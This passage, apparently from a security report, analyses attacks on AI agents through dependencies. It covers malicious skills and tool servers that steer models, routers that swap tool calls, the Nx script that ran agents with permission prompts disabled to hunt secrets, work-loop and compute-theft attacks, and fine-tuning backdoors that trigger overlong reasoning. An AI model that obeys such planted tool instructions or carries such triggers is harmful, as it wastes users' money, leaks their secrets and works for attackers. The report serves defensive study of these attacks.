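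Li and colleagues give little weight to denial-of-service vulnerabilities because most affect programs that act as servers. That makes sense for an attacker who wants to take control of a machine, but some of the 47 reachable cases look more useful to one who only wants to stop an agent. Thirteen involve either a crash in a library that reads configuration files or an infinite loop in PyPDF2, a library for reading PDFs. A specially written PDF could hang a skill that uses PyPDF2, and an unattended agent might then wait until a time limit ended the call.

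The registry study also found risks that a scan of packages would miss. An estimated 910 skills had a risky installation command in their instructions, such as one that downloads a script and immediately runs it. Only about 40 had one in a separate installation script. The host doesn't run either kind automatically, but the model reads the instructions each time it uses the skill and may follow them.

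### Tool servers

A tool server can influence the model before the agent calls any of its tools, because the model uses the tools' descriptions to decide what to do next. A false description can make a tool seem necessary for every task, prompt the model to supply more information than the task requires, or make the tool appear to come from another server.

Once the agent calls a tool, the server also controls the reply that the model reads when choosing its next step. A malicious reply might contain false information or direct the agent to another tool. It could also report a finished job as incomplete so that the agent tries again.

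*When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible attacks into twelve categories, according to which part of the server the attacker uses. A server can offer tools, resources (data for the agent to read) and reusable prompts. An attacker can tamper with the description, code or output of each, which makes nine categories. The other three cover the server's public description, the settings that users copy into their host, and the code that starts the server. Denial of service appears in four categories: tool output, resource code, resource output and prompt output.

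Zhao and colleagues built working examples for all twelve and report that the attacks worked across a range of hosts and models. They also found existing scanners for tool servers inadequate. In their scenario, the attacker publishes a new server under an attractive name and persuades people to install it. An attacker who took over an established server would have the same powers and already have its users.

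Many hosts start every configured server automatically when they open, and some configurations also download the newest version of the server at each start. These common settings make a takeover easier, since a harmless server can turn malicious without the user doing anything. Remote servers can change even more easily, because their code runs on someone else's machine.

The best-known malicious tool server, postmark-mcp, stole email without steering the model. It was an unofficial server for sending email through the Postmark service. In September 2025, its developer released a version that secretly copied outgoing messages to an outside address. The agent still chose the right tool and sent the right email, but the server's code made the copies, so even a model that never followed malicious instructions would not have prevented the theft.

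### Services between the agent and the model

Many developers place a router such as LiteLLM between their agent and the model. A router normally handles the whole conversation in readable form, including the tool calls in the model's replies.

This gives a malicious router an unusually direct way to control an agent, because it doesn't have to manipulate the model first. When the model requests a command, the router can substitute another and send the altered request to the host, which would ordinarily treat it as the model's own. The altered call may then enter the retained history, so that on the next pass it appears to the model as its own earlier call.

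A router can also slow an agent without changing the text of any message. It could delay each reply by a few seconds, send requests to a weaker model, or return errors that make the host retry. Users could mistake any of these for ordinary trouble at the provider. Safety training would do little to prevent them, because the interference happens outside the model.

### Packages and editor extensions

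A compromised package can use an agent that the victim has already installed. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building JavaScript projects. A script that ran during installation searched the machine for cryptocurrency wallets, access tokens and other secrets. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude Code, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with permission prompts switched off and instructed it to list files likely to contain something valuable. The script then uploaded what it had collected to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

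Ordinary code could also have done the agents' job by searching for files by name. But a language model can recognise a promising file in an unexpected place, and the attackers only had to describe what they wanted. The script started its own session, so they didn't need to interfere with a task in progress.

The script in the Nx attack also tried to shut machines down by adding a shutdown command to the files that run whenever the user opens a new terminal window. The command needed administrator rights, so many users would have seen a password prompt first. If the machine didn't require a password, opening a terminal could shut it down immediately. This would also stop any agent working there, though nothing in the script specifically targeted agents.

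On 17 February 2026, someone with a stolen publishing token released version 2.3.0 of the command-line package for Cline, an open-source coding agent. The release added an installation step that put a second agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines without their choosing it. It didn't change Cline's own program, so Cline behaved as before. OpenClaw can have extensive access to a computer once someone sets it up.

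A more openly destructive attack used an editor extension. In July 2025, an attacker added instructions to an official release of Amazon's Q Developer extension for Visual Studio Code, telling the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said an error in the inserted code prevented it from running. The instructions still went out through the trusted product's normal update system.

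### What the attackers were after

Most of these attackers wanted information they could use or sell. ClawHavoc, the Nx attack and the malicious release of LiteLLM collected credentials, and postmark-mcp copied private email. Developers' machines are attractive targets because they often hold keys to source code, cloud accounts and publishing systems. Attackers can use those keys to compromise another package.

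Older supply-chain attacks show similar priorities. Qu and colleagues examined more than 150 incidents from 2021 to 2026 before drawing up fourteen specific categories of attack. Five involve stealing secrets or sending data out, and most of the others involve gaining or keeping control of a system. Cryptocurrency mining is the only one whose main purpose is to use up the victim's computing power. The researchers set out to study theft and tampering, however, so the categories don't show how common each motive is among attackers.

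Two of the incidents included attempts to cause disruption. The instructions in Amazon's extension called for deleting files and cloud resources, which could have taken services offline, and the Nx script tried to turn off computers. Neither attack included an attempt to slow an agent, and none of the incidents described here involved a planted delay, a work loop or an attempt to run up a model bill.

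A thief has little reason to slow an agent down, because a developer who notices the delay may also find the theft. Sabotage or extortion would be more plausible motives for a slowdown. Incident reports may also miss such attacks, because a modest slowdown is easy to overlook, whereas credential theft is often discovered when someone uses the stolen credentials.

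## How a dependency makes an agent do more work than the task needs

The Work Loop attack kept agents busy by dividing its instructions among several skills. A single malicious tool can also keep an agent busy, by withholding an answer until the agent completes extra steps. These steps look like part of the task and the answer is correct, so the user gets the right result but pays more for it.

### An answer held back

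Suppose an agent needs an exchange rate, and an attacker controls the tool server that supplies it. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, tested an attack that would work like this:

1. The agent calls the tool. According to the tool's description, each call must include a step number and a long list of numbers. The list has nothing to do with exchange rates.
2. The server checks the list. If the model has abbreviated it, the server returns an error and a request for the full version.
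3. Once the list is complete, the server reports progress and requests the next step, along with another full list.
4. After the final step, the server returns the exchange rate, just as an honest server would have done at the start.

The tool keeps its name and original function. Once the server has code to count the steps and check the lists, the attacker can adjust the attack by editing only the descriptions and messages the model reads.

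The agent has little reason to refuse. It chose the tool, each reply reports progress, and it can't finish the task without the tool's answer. Legitimate services make similar demands, such as a multi-step login. Under the instructions for an automated code reviewer in *OverServe* (2026), a study of resource attacks on agents in online business software, it is normal for a tool to suggest fixing a problem with other tools and then checking again. Rejecting every such tool would also exclude many legitimate ones.

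Hosts and providers often cap the length of a single model reply, but that cap doesn't limit the whole task. If *M* is the cap, *n* is the number of model calls and $y_k$ is the number of output tokens in call *k*, then

$$\text{total output} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} y_k \leq nM$$

An attack that lengthens a single reply can produce at most *M* tokens, the limit for one reply. Here the model starts a new reply for every tool call, and the limit applies to each reply separately. The long lists go into the tool calls, so the final answer can stay short. Each list also remains in the history, which makes later inputs longer.

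Zhou and colleagues set *M* at 16,384 tokens and limited the attack to six tool calls, for a maximum of 98,304 tokens. Many hosts allow more calls. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compares three agent set-ups, two of which stop after 40 rounds or turns and one after 25 steps. Forty replies at the same cap could total 655,360 tokens.

### Six models in a simulator

Zhou and colleagues attacked a simulated agent, not a working product. They built it from Qwen-Agent, an open-source framework, and took 261 queries from ToolBench and 203 from BFCL, both public test collections. Each query needed a single tool. They turned the tools into servers that returned fixed placeholder answers, and dropped queries that didn't reliably lead to a tool call.

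A search program then refined the wording of the malicious servers. A language model made one small edit at a time, and the program ran a few queries to see how the agent responded. It first looked for wording that took the agent through every step in order, and then for wording that also produced full-length lists. The formal goal was

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}[C] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr[\text{task succeeds}] \geq p_{\min}$$

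where *θ* is the server's text, *C* is the number of output tokens and $p_{\min}$ is the lowest success rate the attacker will accept. The attacker wants the agent to succeed, because a wrong answer might lead the user to investigate.

On average, the six models produced between 57,255 and 90,298 output tokens per query under attack, depending on the model and the test collection. Mistral Large had the highest amplification factor, with output on BFCL rising 658-fold, from 87 tokens per query to 57,255. Seed-32B had the lowest, at about 66 on ToolBench. It produced more tokens under attack than Mistral Large did, but it also produced far more in the normal test, at 1,298 per query. The factor therefore depends heavily on how many tokens the agent normally produces. Zhou and colleagues describe the 658-fold increase as an increase in cost, but it counts only output tokens, not input tokens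 or price.

The agents usually still got the right answer. Llama-3.3-70B had the best of the twelve results, succeeding on 96.2% of ToolBench queries under attack, compared with 98.1% normally. The success rate fell by about 9 percentage points on average, and Llama-DeepSeek-70B's fell from 95.4% to 76.3% on BFCL. These figures probably overstate the harm to users' results, because the attack figure counts a correct answer as a failure if the agent didn't take the long route.

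The search made the attack more reliable but wasn't essential. Agents using a handwritten version of the malicious server still averaged 32,853 to 71,032 tokens per query. With Qwen-3-32B on ToolBench, the handwritten version succeeded in 51.3% of cases and the refined one in 80.5%. An attacker without a search program could therefore still waste a lot of computation, but would break more tasks and so be easier to notice.

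The researchers ran the models on their own machine, with eight H200 GPUs and 25 queries at a time, so they could also measure energy and memory use. The attack increased energy use by a factor of roughly 100 to 560. For Llama on ToolBench, it rose from 5.63 watt-hours to 3,159. The attack also filled much of the key-value cache, the GPU memory where a model server stores its calculations for earlier tokens to avoid repeating them. Peak use was usually below 1% in normal runs and reached 35% to 74% under attack.

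With so much of the cache in use, the machine had less room for other requests. Ordinary queries running at the same time received tokens about half as fast on average. With Seed-32B on ToolBench, the rate fell from 4,001 tokens per second to 1,417. In a company that runs its own model server, a malicious tool installed by one team could therefore slow down colleagues who have never installed it.

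### The same design in a working agent

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried the same design in OpenClaw, with its usual tools, installed skills and retained history. They packaged the attack as a skill that presents the lists as a check required by a data provider and includes a script to verify each one. The skill also tells the agent to show friendly progress messages, which can hide the tool calls from someone using a text interface.

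They tested three settings. The mildest required a list of 50 numbers at each of two stages, the middle one 1,000 numbers at each of three, and the most demanding 2,000 numbers at each of five. Across the three models and all settings, the agents used between 2.74 and 16.40 times as many input tokens as in a normal request. At the most demanding setting, the median results were:

| Model | Input tokens, normal | Input tokens, attack | Factor | Cost, normal | Cost, attack | Correct answer? |
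|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.40 | $0.0193 | $0.2861 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.87 | $0.0078 | $0.0227 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.12 | $0.1869 | $1.0112 | No |

For Gemini, the attack added about 27 cents to a request that normally cost two cents. A user might not notice the increase on one request, but a service that handled a thousand such requests a day would pay an extra $267 daily. With Claude, the user would have paid about a dollar and received no usable answer. Claude spent much of its effort on trial and error, and its history grew until the host had to shorten it. Dong, Lu and colleagues combined token counts from before and after that point, so Claude's figure is less exact than the others.

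The dollar amounts are upper bounds because they leave out the discount that providers often give for cached input, which is text they have recently processed. Gemini's cached and uncached input both rose about sixteenfold, so the discount would lower the bill but hardly change the factor by which it rose. DeepSeek's uncached input rose only about 1.5-fold, so its real cost probably rose by less than the table shows.

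The 16.40 figure for Gemini can also vary from run to run. In one successful run at the same setting, Gemini used 8.89 times as many tokens as in the matched normal run. The attack added nine model calls and 56 seconds.

### Why the factors are so much smaller

The factors of 16 and 658 measure different things. Zhou and colleagues counted output tokens, while Clawdrain's headline range covers input. It is fairer to compare output alone, and by that measure the OpenClaw agents used 2.12 to 15.55 times as many tokens as normal, still far below 658.

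Much of the gap comes from agents that used a script to generate the numbers. The most demanding setting required 10,000 numbers in all, but Gemini produced only 1,273 output tokens, far too few to write them out. It began by writing parts of the lists itself, then wrote a script to generate them. DeepSeek switched to a script early on, so its input tokens rose only slightly, from 149,523 at the mildest setting to 154,844 at the most demanding. In the simulator, each task involved a single tool, so the model had to write every number itself.

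Dong, Lu and colleagues tried to make the shortcut harder. To stop the agent from submitting the same list twice, they required each stage's list to include a new value that the agent learned only from the previous reply. DeepSeek read the new value and updated its script. The attack still created extra work. A script saves the model from writing the list, but the agent still has to make the calls, and each call includes the growing history.

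OpenClaw's normal requests are also much larger because every model call includes the installed skills' instructions and the retained history. Even a simple request used at least 13,337 input tokens. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) reports similar overhead in other agents, whose input grew roughly in line with the number of enabled tools.

The same number of wasted tokens increases usage by a smaller factor when an agent normally uses more tokens. An extra 200,000 input tokens would multiply Gemini's normal usage by 16 but Claude's by only 4.3. For whoever pays the bill, the added cost per task is therefore more useful than the factor.

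### Tools that send the agent in circles

A coding agent built for everyday use doesn't always limit the damage. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) caused much larger increases in work in one such agent, Qwen-Code, by adding 14 malicious tools to its tool list. Unlike the exchange-rate server, these tools provided nothing the task needed. Their descriptions made them look like part of careful work, and their replies sent the agent from one tool to the next.

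Some of the tools required the agent to confirm repeatedly that its work was correct. Others took it through analysis, checking and revision, then returned it to the first stage. A third group added side questions, such as how the solution would handle unusual cases or what other methods might work. A careful programmer might do any of these things once. Lee and colleagues define a cycle as a chain of tool calls, each prompted by text from the previous tool, that eventually returns to a tool the agent has already used.

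The exchange-rate attack ends after a set number of steps, but a cycle continues until the model breaks out of it or the host reaches a limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) treats this as a structural flaw in the agent, in which tool results or model outputs can keep triggering costly actions without an effective limit. An agent with this flaw can get stuck in a cycle by accident, or a malicious tool server can cause one deliberately.

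For the Qwen-Code test, Lee and colleagues chose seven programming problems that every model could solve in a standard installation. The agent had 44 ordinary tools in the normal runs and 58 in the attack runs. The researchers ran each combination five times, limited each session to 1,000 turns, and counted both input and output tokens.

| Model | Tokens, ordinary tools | Tokens, malicious tools added | Token factor | Time factor |
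|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4 | 27.5 |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4 | 9.5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5 | 7.1 |

MiniMax's average time rose from 82 seconds to about 38 minutes. A few problems had a large effect on the averages. GLM-4.6 used 123 million tokens on one of them, 971 times its normal amount, and that problem alone accounts for about half of its average in the table. In the most extreme cases, the agent used up its budget and produced no output.

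Most of these baselines were at least as large as OpenClaw's, so a large baseline doesn't guarantee a small factor. The number of turns probably matters more. Clawdrain releases the answer after at most five stages, while Qwen-Code could continue for hundreds of turns. Scripts would also help less here, because most of the tools require written analysis, which is harder to generate with a short program than a list of numbers is.

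Lee and colleagues also tested a simpler general-purpose agent, where the increase reached 14.59 times. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, most models kept roughly their normal accuracy while using 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens. But on HumanEval, which requires short programs, three models got fewer than 10% right. The researchers suggest that coding involves more checks, and the tools can divert the agent at each one. An agent may run out of budget before it finishes, or spoil a correct program while revising it.

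In most comparisons, the malicious tools did as much damage or more when the agent also had 100 ordinary tools. With GLM-4.7 on HumanEval, for example, the factor rose from 7.6 with only the malicious tools to 14.6 with both kinds. The researchers think calls to ordinary tools make the repetition less regular and harder for the model to recognise.

The researchers also tried to shorten the model's reasoning by blocking words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often introduce another round of thought. Token use still rose by as much as 15.37 times, because the method shortens each reply but the agent was making more calls.

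Lee and colleagues' tools made up 14 of the 58 in the set, nearly a quarter, although they describe them as a small addition to a normal set. They didn't test how few would be enough. They used only openly available models, partly because an attack on a commercial service could break its terms of use. The results therefore show how badly a loop can go wrong in a real coding agent, but give no rate for Codex or Claude Code.

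### Work for somebody else

Wasting tokens costs the victim money but earns the attacker none. *LeechHijack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that instead makes the victim's agent answer questions for the attacker.

When the agent calls the malicious tool, the tool does its normal job but saves the result. It fetches a question from the attacker's server and returns that instead. The model treats the question as part of the task and works out an answer. On the agent's next call, the tool sends the answer to the attacker and gives the agent the saved result. The only special permission the tool needs is network access, which many legitimate tools also need.

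The researchers used questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, as the attacker's work. Each question used an average of 18.62% as many tokens as a normal request and added about three seconds, or 3.33%, to the running time. Agents' token use varies so much from run to run that the total sometimes fell during an attack, so a user comparing two bills could easily miss the extra work. On one set of tasks, Qwen's average fell from 50,280 tokens to 45,335.

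The average success rate of 77.25% in the paper's abstract is for DeepSeek alone, across three agent set-ups and two collections of user tasks. Other models were less useful to the attacker. Gemini answered only 43.62% of the stolen questions correctly in the one set-up where the team reported its score, compared with a published score of 83.40% on the same test. The attacker could send each question to several victims and take the most common answer, but would then need more victims for the same amount of work.

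The attack may make the agent less accurate on the user's own task, as well as making it use extra tokens. In Pydantic-AI, one of the agent frameworks Zhang and colleagues tested, accuracy on the user's tasks fell in six of seven comparisons, by 7 to 25 percentage points. Some of these comparisons probably cover few tasks, so part of the drop may be chance, but the results don't fully support the paper's conclusion that the attack leaves the user's task unharmed.

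An increase of a fifth is small compared with those in Qwen-Code, but someone stealing computation has good reason to keep it small, because a victim who notices nothing will keep the tool installed. The attacker could also publish a harmless tool, wait until many people use it and then start sending questions. Stealing computation gives attackers a financial motive that a plain slowdown lacks.

### A model trained to write too much

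A compromised model file can cause the same problem without a malicious tool. An attacker can train a model to write far too much in certain situations and behave normally otherwise.

Asking a model for endless text doesn't work very well. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) sent seven models 125 requests for very long outputs, such as repeating a word thousands of times. The average reply length stayed below 2,000 tokens. They found that the length of a model's replies is limited by the longest examples in its fine-tuning data, the extra training material developers use to adapt a model to particular tasks.

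The researchers therefore used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on nine ordinary examples and a longer one, in which the reply repeated some text up to the maximum length. The attack cost less than a dollar. When later asked to repeat something, both models wrote until they reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. Versions trained on ten ordinary examples averaged 489 and 584 tokens. On other requests, the poisoned models' replies had about the same length and quality as before.

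A single bad example was enough to poison a model, but the dataset had only ten examples, so the test doesn't show that one would have the same effect among thousands. The effect also appeared only when the poisoned models were asked to repeat something, which is rare in ordinary work.

Someone who publishes a whole model has more control. Gao and colleagues describe a version in which the attacker chooses a trigger phrase and omits the usual end-of-reply marker from the poisoned examples. After the trigger, the model tends to keep writing because it hasn't learned where to stop. The researchers extended the attack to agents that write code, operate a computer or shop online. When the trigger appears, such an agent gets stuck in a loop or repeats an action.

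Many newer models reason in a separate stretch of text before they answer. Users may never see this text, but they usually pay for it. Kumar and colleagues exploited this in 2025 with OverThink, the starting point for later attacks on hidden reasoning. The attacker places a demanding puzzle, such as a Sudoku, in a document that the model is likely to retrieve. The model spends tokens on the puzzle and can still answer the user's question correctly. The attacker needs to control the document but not the model.

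Zhou and colleagues tried OverThink on their six models for comparison. Their tasks involved no retrieved documents, so they put the puzzle in the user's request. Average output rose by a factor of about 1.5 to 34, most in GLM-4.5-Air. The average never exceeded 13,053 tokens because the extra reasoning had to fit into one reply. Success rates also fell for some models, including GLM-4.5-Air, which dropped from 95.0% to 57.5% on ToolBench.

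In *BadThink*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) moved the attack from the document into the model's weights by poisoning between 10% and 40% of the fine-tuning data for six open models. Each poisoned example contained an oddly worded request for careful thought, followed by a long passage that sounded relevant but added no reasoning step, and then the original reasoning and the correct answer. A language model wrote many versions of the passage, scored them for fluency and relevance, and used the best ones to write more.

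On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the trigger made the reasoning more than 17 times as long in the strongest case. In nearly all tests, every triggered run produced at least twice the normal amount of reasoning. The final answers largely stayed the same, so a buyer who checked only accuracy would probably find nothing wrong. A check of reasoning length would also miss the problem unless it included the trigger.

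The attacker's main difficulty is getting the trigger into the model's input, because ordinary users are unlikely to write it themselves. With an agent, the attacker could put the trigger elsewhere, such as in a skill, a tool description or an instruction file. Liu and colleagues tested single mathematics questions, not agents, so using the trigger this way is untested. An instruction file is part of every input, so if the attack worked, a trigger there could make the model overthink on every call.

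## Why retained tool results make costs grow faster than the number of calls

Retained history counts as input again on every call, so a malicious tool can make every later call more expensive by returning one large result early in a session. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues measured how much a tool can add to the bill this way and what happens when the host keeps less of that history.

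### The arithmetic of resending

Suppose a session starts with *P* tokens of input, including the general instructions, the tool descriptions and the developer's request. Each tool call then returns *T* tokens, and the host keeps them all. The first model call sends *P* tokens, the second *P + T* and the third *P + 2T*. Over *N* calls, the total is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \bigl(P + (k-1)T\bigr) = NP + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}T$$

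The first term grows in proportion to the number of calls, and the second grows roughly with the square of that number. For simplicity, the formula omits the model's own output, which also adds to the history.

If *P* is 5,000 and *T* is 1,000, five calls use 25,000 + 10,000 = 35,000 tokens. Fifty calls use 250,000 + 1,225,000 = 1,475,000 tokens, so making ten times as many calls uses about 42 times as many tokens. Ten separate sessions of five calls would use only 350,000 tokens, because each would start with an empty history.

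A large result also adds more tokens the earlier it arrives. In a session of 50 calls, the host resends the first result 49 times and the forty-fifth five times, so a 20,000-token result would add 980,000 tokens if it came first and 100,000 if it came forty-fifth.

Sessions vary in length even without an attacker. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the same task in the same configuration took from 7 to 18 turns. With the figures above, 7 turns would use 56,000 tokens and 18 turns would use 243,000.

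The growth slows once the history reaches the host's limit. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) describes the cost of each turn as rising until the window is full and then levelling off. If the host never sends more than *W* tokens at once, *N* calls can use at most *NW* tokens. That can still be expensive, because with a limit of 200,000 tokens, each call in a full session would carry 40 times as much input as the first call in the example.

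### What caching changes

Most of each input repeats the previous one, so much of it can qualify for the cached-input discount. The discount covers only the opening part that exactly matches an earlier input, and the model has to process everything after the first difference.

According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, reading a token from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price on most of its models, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.1. Storing a token for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal price. On its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times its normal input price to store a token for at least 30 minutes, and a tenth or a twentieth of the normal price to read it.

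Let *w* be the price of storing a token and *r* the price of reading it back, both as multiples of the normal price. With a perfect cache, the session costs as much as this number of full-price tokens:

$$w\bigl[P + (N-1)T\bigr] + r\left[(N-1)P + \frac{(N-1)(N-2)}{2}T\right]$$

The squared term is still there, multiplied by *r*. With *P* and *T* as before and *w* at 1.25, the costs in full-price tokens are:

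| Price of a cached token | 5 calls | 50 calls | 500 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | 35,000 | 1,475,000 | 127,250,000 |
| One tenth | 13,850 | 209,600 | 13,304,600 |
| One twentieth | 12,550 | 138,550 | 6,967,300 |
| One fortieth | 11,900 | 103,025 | 3,798,650 |

At a tenth of the normal price, going from 5 calls to 50 raises the cost about 15 times instead of 42. At a fortieth, the cost rises only about ninefold, slightly less than the tenfold increase in calls. In longer sessions, cost grows faster than the number of calls at both prices. Going from 50 calls to 500 raises it 63 times at a tenth of the normal price and 37 times at a fortieth.

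Coding agents show a similar pattern. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) analysed 600 published runs with a median length of 60 to 134 turns, depending on the model and host. In a simulation of a nearly perfect cache, 98.6% of the input came from the cache, and ignoring the discount for cached input overstated costs about sevenfold. Cost still grew with the number of turns to the power of 1.23, so ten times as many turns cost about 17 times as much.

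The number of turns explained 84% of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale), while the average size of the tool results explained only 4%. But these were ordinary tools, with median result sizes of 118 to 286 tokens. A malicious tool can return far more, so result size could matter much more than it did here.

Caches don't always work this well. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, 57.9% of the input on Mistral's service came from the cache, which cut the total cost by 50.2%. On Groq's service, only 2.0% of the input came from the cache, and the total cost fell by 0.9%. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) reports savings of about 80% for GPT-5.2 and about 40% for another model. Developers can also lose the discount by setting up caching incorrectly, a problem that *Silent and Costly* (2026) examines.

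A compromised dependency could also reduce the caching discount. The tool descriptions come near the start of the input, and the cached text has to match from the beginning, so a tool server that changed its list of tools mid-session could make the provider process the whole history again. A slow tool could have the same effect by letting the cache expire. With Claude Opus 5.5, reading a 100,000-token history from the cache costs two cents, while storing it again costs 50 cents. The five-minute sleep in NVIDIA's demonstration would be long enough to cause this if an agent using Anthropic's five-minute cache ran the program and waited for it. None of these studies tested either method as an attack.

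A longer history can also raise the price of each token. Anthropic charges five times as much for Claude Haiku 5.5 when an input exceeds 100,000 tokens, and cached tokens count towards that threshold. The higher rate applies to the whole request, including the output.

### A tool that pads its results

Zhang and colleagues tested padded results with six model families, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. Their malicious tool looked like an ordinary one, and each reply combined filler with a plausible reason to call the tool again. For example, a document search might return partial matches with a note that more were on the next page.

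The researchers built six versions of the attack, which raised the cost through larger tool results, longer model output or more turns:

- The direct version returned blocks of filler and asked for another call.
- The second varied the format and length of the filler, to avoid checks for repeated text.
- The third spread its requests across several tools.
- The stealth version started with small results and enlarged them once the session was under way.
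- The fifth asked the model for long written analyses, since output tokens usually cost more than input tokens.
- The adaptive version enlarged its results for as long as the agent kept calling, while trying to stay below any limit.

The main experiment covered 243 runs, including ordinary ones for comparison. The researchers could calculate costs for only 78 sessions, 69 attacks and nine ordinary sessions, from a larger set of 256, because the rest used models without a listed price.

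The most expensive attack cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive ordinary session. The average was $0.82 for attacks and $0.014 for ordinary sessions. Of the 69 attacks, 51 cost more than $0.10, the level at which the researchers' spending cap would have stopped them. These figures use the full price for all input, so a bill with a caching discount could be lower.

The direct version cost the most, averaging $1.43. The version that asked for long analyses averaged $0.29, but only three of its sessions had a price, so it may not be the weaker attack in general.

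Input amplification depended largely on how long the agent kept going. Its correlation with the average number of turns was 0.79 across the models and four of the attacks. With Llama, the direct attack ended within two turns in all nine runs. The stealth version returned smaller results at first, but it kept the session going longer and caused about 17 times as much amplification on average.

In a separate test where every session made exactly four tool calls, the attacks cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as comparable ordinary sessions. A host that ends a session early therefore avoids most of the cost.

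### Why the largest ratio misleads

One session with Mistral Large reached an amplification of 14,293. This doesn't mean the attack made a normal task 14,293 times as expensive. Zhang and colleagues call their measure the input Cost Amplification Factor (CAF) and define it as

$$\text{CAF} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k}{p_1}$$

where $p_k$ is the number of input tokens in call *k*. Despite its name, the measure doesn't include prices. Its baseline is the first call of the attacked session, so any session with more than one call has a CAF above 1, whether or not anyone is attacking it.

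A small first call makes the CAF very large. A session with 50 calls and results of 1,000 tokens has a CAF of 295 if it starts with 5,000 tokens. If it starts with only 100 tokens, the CAF is 12,300, even though the session uses fewer tokens in total. Zhang and colleagues' attack sessions began with a request of 2 to 10 tokens, and the first input was far smaller than a working coding agent's. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) gives a median starting input of 19,000 tokens for everyday use of Claude Code and Codex. With that start, the same 50 calls would have a CAF of about 114.

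It is more useful to compare attacks with ordinary sessions on the same model. These are the median CAFs for the direct attack:

| Model | Ordinary session | Direct attack | Attack ÷ ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 5,778.3 | 162 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2 | 106.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.3 | 39.8 | 0.9 |
| Mistral Large | 23.7 | 4,336.6 | 183 |
| Nemotron 120B | 55.1 | 3,599.8 | 65 |
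| Qwen 3 235B | 1.0 | 833.9 | 834 |

On Llama, the median attack had a slightly lower CAF than the median ordinary session. Qwen's ratio is the highest partly because its ordinary sessions had a CAF of 1.0, meaning they ended after a single call. The comparison between attacks and ordinary sessions is rough because each CAF depends on the size of the session's first input.

Comparing costs in dollars avoids this problem. The average attack cost about 59 times as much as the average ordinary session, although the ordinary average comes from only nine sessions on a mix of models.

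### When a few dollars become serious

A developer might not notice a single charge of $3.40. If an agent ran every hour at that cost, the bill would reach $81.60 a day, or $2,448 over 30 days. The same schedule would cost $18 if each run cost as much as the most expensive ordinary session.

Agents that review code can run far more often. A company that ran one 200 times a day would pay $164 a day if each run incurred the average attack cost, compared with $2.80 for ordinary sessions. Over 30 days, it would pay $4,920 instead of $84. Each run starts with a new history, so these costs grow in proportion to the number of runs.

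Costs rise faster when sessions run in parallel. Zhang and colleagues ran two short attack sessions at the same time on Cerebras, another model provider. Each stopped after two turns and cost about a third of a cent, but together they cost $0.116 a minute. If an attacker could sustain that rate, the sessions would cost $10 after 86 minutes and $167 after a day. When the researchers spaced the sessions out, the rate fell to about a cent a minute, and reaching $10 would have taken more than 16 hours.

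### Keeping, deleting or compressing the history

A host could avoid much of the cost by discarding old tool results, but the agent may still need them. Zhang and colleagues compared three policies. The first kept every result in full. The second kept the latest result and replaced earlier ones from untrusted tools with a short note naming their source. The third replaced results with short lists of facts, which the host produced by fixed rules without calling a model.

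They tried each policy on two sets of 12 tasks, using one model on Groq and one on Mistral, for a total of 144 sessions. In the first set, each new result repeated the facts found so far and added irrelevant text, so the agent could safely lose the earlier ones. Keeping everything raised the average cost by the following amounts:

| Provider | Compared with deletion | Compared with compression |
|---|---|---|
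| Groq | 22.3% | 21.2% |
| Mistral | 35.9% | 30.0% |

In the second set, each step supplied a different record that the agent needed for its final answer. Compression succeeded on 11 of the 12 tasks with Groq and 10 with Mistral, while deletion succeeded on only 2 with each provider. One deletion failure was a technical error, but this makes little difference to the result.

The median saving in the first set was about a hundredth of a cent per session. Savings would probably be larger in longer sessions. In the earlier example without caching, keeping every result instead of only the latest one costs 21% more over five calls and almost five times as much over 50.

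Deleting old tool results can work much better in coding. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) tested an agent on 500 real software problems in *The Complexity Trap*, replacing each tool result with a short placeholder once it was more than ten turns old. This cut costs by 51% to 57% in four of five model configurations and by about 10% in the fifth. The share of problems solved rose in three configurations and fell in two, with the largest drop from 40.4% to 36.4%.

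These results don't necessarily conflict. The coding agent kept its last ten results and all its reasoning, and it could usually read a file again. In Zhang and colleagues' second set, the agent lost each record after one step and needed all of them at the end. The placeholders only slow the growth, because the agent's reasoning and tool calls still accumulate.

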